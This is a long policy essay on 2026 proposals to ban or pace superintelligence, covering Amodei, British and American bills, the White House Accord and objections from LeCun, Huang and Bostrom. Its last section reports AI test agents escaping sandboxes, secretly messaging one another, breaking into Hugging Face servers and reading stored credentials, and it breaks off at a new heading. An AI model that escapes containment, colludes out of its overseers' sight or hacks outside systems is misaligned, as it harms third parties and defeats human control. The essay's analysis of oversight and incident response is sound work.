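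Amodei said he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now supports slowing down because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

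This is a good argument for slowing down, but it isn't a reason to prefer a slowdown to a ban, since researchers could study today's models just as well under a ban. Amodei gave his reasons for that preference in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

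Those reasons are stronger arguments against halting all AI development than against banning only superintelligence. Medical research could continue under a narrow ban, and systems well short of superintelligence may be enough to find many of the cures he hopes for. His objection is stronger if lawmakers cannot distinguish superintelligence from ordinary frontier models, and neither the British nor the American bill makes that distinction well.

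Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hinton wants developers to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Both positions allow for building it eventually, but they differ on what developers should do while nobody knows whether it is safe.

### Altman and Musk

Within hours, Sam Altman replied on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would "do the same". Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes both.

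Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described Amodei, Altman and Musk as publicly calling for a global slowdown. That description fits Amodei but overstates the other two's support. Altman's only concrete promise was to take the first step, admitting evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. Musk promised nothing. President Trump rejected the plan within two days, and by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly supported it again, according to Grech.

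### The British government's answer

In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the day Hinton's warning appeared, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, accepted much of what worried Sobel (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He reported that AI agents had acted over the summer in ways their operators had not anticipated. He also cited AI Security Institute tests, published in May, showing that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year.

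Narayan nevertheless wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI rather than watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". That ambition gives Britain an obvious reason to avoid life sentences for AI developers. The next day, the government declined to back Sobel's bill and said it was exploring "targeted" action, which Figueiredo took to mean narrower measures against national security risks.

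The government said more about its approach on 28 September, in a reply to Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter asking Burnham to support the bill. According to Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, which allows targeted action where required. For example, the medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic program because it already understands diagnosis. The reply did not name any targeted action the government intended to take.

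Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense when the danger depends on what customers do with a product. It is much less suited to loss of control, which could happen before a company has any customers. Several of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 began during testing, when no hospital, bank or school was using the model and their regulators had no reason to look at it.

Narayan then gave a more surprising reason for not legislating. He said at the Labour Party's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

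John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Even a civil claim may fail if the training took place abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its case after accepting there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

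The deeper problem with Narayan's argument is that neither copyright law nor the shortage of data centres can be relied on to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. Copyright law protects authors, so a company that paid for all its training data could build one without breaking that law. Narayan also promises to end the shortage of data centres, as a country must to develop the most advanced AI, so the shortage will offer only temporary protection if the government succeeds.

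Narayan did keep the option of legislation open. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later he called for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

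### The committee and the Manchester Compact

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led Commons debates on the subject, which let members question ministers but could not change the law. On 18 November Byrne's committee called for an AI safety law and a regulator with the power to halt models.

A regulator of that kind would fill the gap that point-of-use regulation leaves, provided its powers covered models still in development. Parliament would also avoid the hardest problem in Sobel's bill, defining superintelligence in advance, because the regulator could judge whether a particular model was too dangerous to continue developing. But those decisions would depend on the regulator's discretion. It could halt nearly everything if it were cautious, and might halt nothing if ministers had told it to encourage growth.

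Burnham wanted international principles on AI to come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

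Burnham had refused to support Sobel's bill, but he took up the other request in the parliamentarians' September letter, for an agreement through the G20. His principle is close to Hinton's concern about control, but a government could accept it and still let its companies keep trying to build superintelligence, as long as they said humans would stay in charge.

There is a case for Burnham's order of events, because most frontier companies are American or Chinese and a British law on its own would not reach most of their work. But G20 negotiations are slow, and a British regulator could start examining models in the meantime. Amodei likewise treated his own three steps as ones that people could take at the same time.

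### The White House Accord

The American government also avoided legislation. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is about frontier models, and none of its commitments depends on whether a system is more intelligent than people.

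*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

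The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
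| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit, which each company will write for itself. Auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item, the board meeting, is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

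The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but mostly accurate. The accord may still do some good, because it got six competitors to accept outside audits within three months, and a court deciding whether one of them had been careless could consider what it had promised. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

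### What Anthropic wants in law

Anthropic has proposed legislation several times, and its proposals have changed. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework for a federal law, called for frontier developers to publish summaries of their safety tests and regular reports on risk, and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The proposed law would override state laws only on the safety functions it covered.

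On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety campaigners thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

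The word "imminent" could make the power to block almost useless against loss of control. A government can show that a model is about to cause a disaster only if somebody understands the model well enough to predict it. When scientists don't understand a model, which is the situation that frightens Hinton, the government would probably fail to prove its case.

Amodei's November essay was stronger, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also said companies that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly caused. Mowshowitz, who blogs as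 thezvi and signed the 2025 Statement, strongly agreed with both points.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

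Suppose that AI eventually does all the research, so that each model can build its successor almost instantly. If every model must wait *d* days before starting work on the next, there can be at most 365 ÷ *d* generations in a year. The limit is about 26 with a 14-day wait, and between four and six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would give evaluators far more time to examine each model.

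Even the longer wait limits only how often models improve, not how much they improve each time, so it would allow a very large jump as easily as a small one. It would also end on schedule, even if the evaluators had not finished or had found problems. Pacing therefore depends heavily on what happens when an evaluator objects to a model.

### Four points of difference from a ban

| Measure | What it forbids | Who decides | Evidence needed | If a company refuses |
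|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American bills | Developing superintelligence, and some precursors | Legislators, ministers or officials, and courts | Proof of an offence; no proof of safety ends the ban | Prison for individuals; huge fines or closure for companies |
| Amodei's September plan | Nothing, until companies or governments agree on limits | Companies, with evaluators checking | Confirmation that a company has made its model safe enough | Evaluators can report it |
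| White House Accord | Nothing in law | Each company and its board | An auditor's view of whether the controls work | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's October bill | Any model that a court blocks | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | It would be defying a court |

These measures differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company wants to train a much more capable model, and the relevant scientists are evenly split on whether people could control it. A ban would forbid the model if it counted as a superintelligence. Anthropic's October bill would probably allow it, because scientists who were so divided could not show that a catastrophe was imminent. The accord would allow the company to go ahead once its own board was satisfied. Under Amodei's plan, the outcome would depend on what the evaluators concluded and whether the company had to follow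 their conclusions.

Hinton's sentence of 7 September addressed this situation. If the damage could be permanent, as he argues, doubt about whether a system is safe should count against building it. Rules that let a company proceed unless somebody proves danger treat doubt as a reason to allow building, which is wrong for superintelligence, though it may be reasonable for a model whose mistakes people can correct.

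The effect of the kind of regulator Byrne's committee wants would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the regulator had to prove a model dangerous before halting it, the system would resemble Anthropic's bill with a quicker procedure. If developers instead had to satisfy the regulator first, the system would be much closer to a ban that ends once they prove their models safe.

### Companies that race and bans that fail

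Supporters of a ban object that pacing lets companies that are still racing one another set the limits. The political scientist Dave Karpf makes this point, though he has not called for a ban. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

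Karpf also attacked Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks obey their supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties on those that don't. METR cannot impose such penalties on Anthropic, so the company can carry on even after an evaluator reports a problem.

Anthropic's own waiting period supports Karpf, since the company waits 14 days although Amodei thinks a law should require at least 60. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of his plan, so investors do not seem to have expected the restraint to cost much. But the gap also fits Amodei's account of the problem, in which a company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none would fall behind. This is why he wants a rule that applies to all of them.

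Mowshowitz's objection is more basic. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices, and he admits that this works best for the company in the lead. Staying in the lead means building more capable models, so Anthropic must join the race towards superintelligence to make other companies safer. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and for anyone who agrees with him, the improvement doesn't justify joining the race.

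The best reply is that a ban with no political backing restrains nobody. Sobel's bill has no government support, the American bill faces a Republican Congress, and no country had a law specifically about superintelligence when Breese wrote in October. Meanwhile, Anthropic has already taken the small steps of delaying a training run and starting to work with embedded evaluators. The evaluators may also be useful to supporters of a ban, since a government that outlawed superintelligence would need people inside the companies to find out whether anyone was building it.

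That reply compares an existing voluntary measure with a hypothetical law. Amodei's own legislation does not exist either, and the speed limit he wants would also have to get through Congress. Political backing can also change. Burnham's compact followed a campaign whose main demand he had rejected, and asking for a ban may have made the milder request easier to grant.

The two sides are closest on recursive self-improvement. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would ban it, the British draft would prohibit automated AI research without human approval at each stage, and Amodei wants to slow it enough to prevent the full version. A compromise could replace Amodei's fixed waiting period with one that lasts until independent evaluators, backed by law, are satisfied that the new model is safe to use. Companies could still build better AI, but they would need the evaluators' approval to use the most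 dangerous method.

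## The case against a ban

Amodei and the British government oppose a ban although they share much of Hinton's worry. Other opponents reject the worry itself, or think a ban would do more harm than good. They make four arguments: the danger is exaggerated or distant, a ban would let China take the lead, delay would mean preventable deaths and lost wealth, and a ban would give too much power to too few people. It is hard to hold all four at once. If superintelligence is decades away, for example, banning it today would do little harm.

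### An exaggerated or distant danger

Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing down, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control people, that it understands the physical world poorly, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He thinks robots that can predict what will happen next will need a new kind of AI, which his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build. He expects progress to come gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight. He said developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

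The exception for mathematics and software is large. AI research is mostly writing software, and hacking involves attacking it, so a system that was strong in those fields but weak elsewhere could still help build its successor or break into a network. LeCun's point about gradual progress is better. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, people can find and fix its faults before the next one arrives. But developers would have to stop to do that, and Amodei complains that competition leaves too little time.

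The comparison with jets supports the case of LeCun's opponents, because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. This requirement is much like the rule for medicines that Hinton wants to copy.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents with rogue agents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, some of the richest technology companies in the world could not contain the models of 2026, which makes it harder to trust them with a much more capable one.

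If superintelligence is distant, a ban on it changes little for now, as Mowshowitz pointed out about the 2025 Statement. LeCun's view is a stronger objection to the American bill, because the bill would outlaw models that people already use, and he thinks those models do not pose the danger it is meant to prevent.

### Huang's attack on Hinton's forecasts

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, is even more dismissive. In September he said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He also suggested that AI leaders who tell the public otherwise have ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

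In a *New York Times* podcast published on 23 September, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that such talk could frighten young people out of going to college.

Huang is right that no research supports the figure, and Hinton himself calls it a guess. But not knowing a probability is no reason to set it at zero, and Huang's "0% chance" is also a prediction, no better supported by research. The two men were also talking about different periods. AI could have almost no chance of ending the world by 2030 and still have a 10% chance of doing so over thirty years. Huang has an ulterior motive too, because Nvidia would probably lose sales if governments restricted AI.

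Hinton answered in *The Guardian* on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened", as Constantin reported. That and his decades-long bet on neural networks, which now account for most of Nvidia's chip sales, are fair replies to the charge that he is always wrong, but they don't establish whether the right figure is 10%, 1% or 50%.

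Huang's main example of a failed prediction is Hinton's about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Huang, Hinton said that AI would completely replace them within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students (快科技, 2026, *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿*). Hinton was slightly more careful in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

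Radiologists still have jobs. Huang says that reading scans automatically lets hospitals handle more of them and has increased demand for doctors. He distinguishes a job's tasks from its purpose. Software can do the task of analysing an image, but a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients.

In July 2025 Hinton admitted that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are, according to dig.watch. Tripling his five-year forecast would move it to about 2031, so by his own account he was wrong only about the timing. If Huang is right, timing was not the only mistake, because a hospital with perfect scanning software might still want just as many radiologists.

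The failed radiology prediction should lower anyone's confidence in Hinton's dates. In October he thought one or two years remained to prepare. If he is off by the same factor of three, there would be three to six years, and even six is not long to negotiate and enforce a treaty. The failure matters less to his argument about subgoals, which doesn't predict a date. The radiology prediction also depended on hospitals deciding to replace their radiologists, whereas nobody at Hugging Face decided to let OpenAI's agents in.

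Hinton's argument may repeat a mistake he made in 2016, which should worry his supporters. He moved too quickly then from what a machine could do to what would happen in the world, and he may be doing so again in going from "more intelligent than people" to "able to take over". A system can do less damage in a society that has put it in charge of very little. But society would have to choose to limit AI's role in this way, and companies make money by selling AI for larger roles.

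Huang also agrees with Hinton more than it seems from their quarrel. He told Klein that AI companies should not release models they cannot control. But he prefers existing laws to new AI regulation. Existing laws mostly address harm after it has happened, which works better for faulty products than for a loss of control.

### The race with China

President Trump has made the argument about China most prominently, although his view of the danger has shifted. On 14 September he phoned Huang at a conference in Los Angeles and said over speakerphone that robots were not going to take over and that the whole thing was a hoax (IT之家, *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏*, 2026). He blamed China and the Democrats for the fears and called data centres "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years" (The Jerusalem Post, *'China, Democrats hoax'*). By the next morning he had also called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy"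 and described himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He has also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

Two weeks later Trump signed the accord with six AI companies. On 8 November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). According to the *Global Times*' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), he was willing to work with Democrats on guardrails but would not accept rules that would leave the United States far behind China, which he called its only competitor.

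On 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Within a day, Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). Trump's two remarks are compatible, since two governments can agree on rules without accepting a global regulator.

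The argument behind these remarks is that an American ban would stop American companies while Chinese ones carried on. China would then build superintelligence first and gain a decisive military and economic advantage.

Supporters of a ban reply that building superintelligence first would help China or the United States only if that country could control it. This reply is good but incomplete, because by Hinton's own figures there is an 80 to 90% chance that people keep control, and in that case the country that got there first could become enormously powerful. The argument about China therefore still counts heavily against a ban that binds only one side.

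The objection about competition with China is much weaker against a ban that binds both countries, which is why the British and American bills would require their governments to seek agreements abroad. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that the competition was not zero-sum. Her remark shows that this view has respectable support in China, but not that Beijing would comply with a ban. A narrow ban would also leave the United States free to keep its lead in every kind of AI short of superintelligence.

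Countries behind the leaders also make a version of this argument. On 16 September Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* quoted South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that slowing down was a luxury his country did not have. Bae said that a leading country adjusting its speed was in a completely different position from one still catching up. Trump will not slow down because the United States is ahead. If both men's reasons are good, no country has a reason to slow down alone, and only an agreement could change that.

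### The cost of delay

Hinton's comparison with a bus assumes that people are safe without superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the subject respectable, disagrees. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing might save most of them.

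Hinton's case for waiting therefore depends on whether lowering the risk of extinction would save more lives than would be lost during the delay. Suppose that waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 410 million lives on average. If superintelligence could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a delay of nearly seven years would lose as many lives as it saved.

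These inputs are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the risk, how much waiting would change it, or how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, and the answer depends heavily on each.

| Extinction risk before and after the wait | Deaths superintelligence would prevent | Lives saved on average | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | All | 410 million | 6.8 years |
| 10% to 5% | Half | 410 million | 13.7 years |
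| 10% to 9% | All | 82 million | 1.4 years |
| 20% to 5% | All | 1.23 billion | 20.5 years |
| 1% to 0.5% | All | 41 million | 8 months |
| 10% to 10% | All | None | None |

The last row matters most to anyone designing a ban. A delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time well. Sixty million people are about 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion, so on these assumptions another year of waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.73 percentage points.

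Bostrom's own model is more elaborate. It counts years of life rather than lives, and assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The risk shrinks by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. The best time to launch is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

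| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay, and if it is very fast, the work is finished before a long delay is needed.

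These waits are too short because Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die in the first years of delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual rate is about 0.73%, less than a third of that, because most people alive today are not old. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about five years, or a little less after allowing for people growing older.

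A larger disagreement is about when the danger begins. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most from the real system. That is good advice if they can contain the system while they study it. Hinton argues that they might not be able to, in which case the danger would begin before they finish their tests.

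Bostrom's figures count most against a permanent ban. Permanently giving up superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today only if the risk of extinction were above 97%. If superintelligence would add just 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33%, which is still above Hinton's estimate. This is a serious objection to the two open-ended bills but a much weaker one to the 2025 Statement.

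Supporters of a ban can also point out that weaker AI might find many of the cures. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that some other technology would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most of them could then expect to live to see it.

The calculation changes if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only make them wait. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% saves an expected 410 million lives if only people alive today are counted. Adding just ten future generations of the same size raises that to about 4.5 billion, which would justify a delay of 75 years. Bostrom deliberately left future people out of the paper and warned that a full judgement would have to include more than it covers. In 2003 he had argued that even very long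 delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries about surviving to 65, called the new paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, *full speed ahead*).

Even so, giving weight to future people does not justify waiting forever, because other things could also cause extinction. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is the main danger, and to raise it if dangers that superintelligence could prevent, such as engineered diseases, are greater. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, concluded that one should wait until another year of safety progress would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk those other dangers pose in a year. For example, if they carry a 0.1% risk of extinction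 each year, and the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth annually, waiting lowers the total risk for about 22 years. Binder also found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

Lost wealth matters less than lost lives, but it is not trivial. Huang expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and Bostrom thinks the poor and the sick have the most to gain from developing it quickly. Delayed wealth would still benefit people, except those who die before it arrives. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of today's AI industry free to grow. The American bill would cost much more, because it would also pause work on advanced AI.

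### Who would hold the power

In his latest attack on AI safety campaigning, LeCun wrote on X on 22 November that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers of AI "so that open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism", according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open-weight models.

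LeCun has identified a real danger, whatever Amodei's motives. If governments outlawed open-weight models and let a few companies sell closed ones, those companies would control a technology that everybody needs. Licensing can have a similar effect, because a large company can afford the lawyers and safety tests and a small one may not be able to. The same objection applies to the ban Hinton wanted in 2024 on releasing the weights of big models.

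A ban on superintelligence is different because it would also apply to the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose the most, since they are closest to building superintelligence. LeCun's criticism therefore applies better to the milder proposals and to the parts of the American bill that would require a charter for advanced AI or forbid people from possessing certain models.

The more serious worry about a ban is that it could give governments too much power. Dean Ball raised this about the 2025 Statement, and Bostrom has since set out how it could happen. If a pause exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk that somebody would use AI to stage a coup. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this only if inspectors could check every country. A body with such powers might drift towards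 worldwide totalitarianism, but a weaker one could let the least cooperative states continue in secret.

Supporters of a ban answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any inspectorate. Whoever controlled it could outthink every rival, and no court or parliament could easily hold them to account. Hinton seems to share this concern. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he told *The Guardian* that Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel see themselves as supermen and think people like them should run society. A voter who distrusts both governments and billionaires has some reason to prefer the inspectors, because elections can replace the governments that appoint them.

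That reply is convincing as long as building a superintelligence takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can monitor without intruding on anyone else. It would be less convincing if the necessary hardware became cheap. Bostrom warns that a pause could last until superintelligence could run on consumer computers, when enforcing it might mean monitoring everyone. He suggests that a more limited agreement might carry less risk. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. This would not require a world authority, but the pause would end on a set date, whether or not scientists had agreed by then that it was safe to continue.

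## What the containment failures of 2026 show about loss of control

Amodei, the sponsors of the American bill and the scientists who signed October's letter all pointed to incidents in 2026 in which AI models under test got onto the internet and broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the test. Some people interpret these incidents as misalignment, in which capable agents have begun to pursue goals past the limits people set for them, much as Hinton's argument about subgoals predicts. Others interpret them as security failures, in which companies ran hacking software on badly secured systems and gave it badly specified tasks, and the software did roughly what it was asked to do.

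The difference matters to the case for a ban because a company can fix poor security and continue working towards superintelligence, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop agents from knowingly overstepping their limits.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and it left out the safeguards that protect its commercial products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

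The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and then Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

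According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

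Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, through its AI-based monitoring. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, though it did not yet know whose system it was. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight model instead, which counts against the security argument for outlawing such models.

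An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day it connected them with the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. Sanders's office, arguing for the American bill, said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That is about right for the July escape, but it is generous to the company, because people at OpenAI had seen the first signs about eight weeks earlier:

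- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were out again the next day.

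OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the company had also paused some of its other training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold later in August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning during this kind of training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

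### Cheating, or something worse

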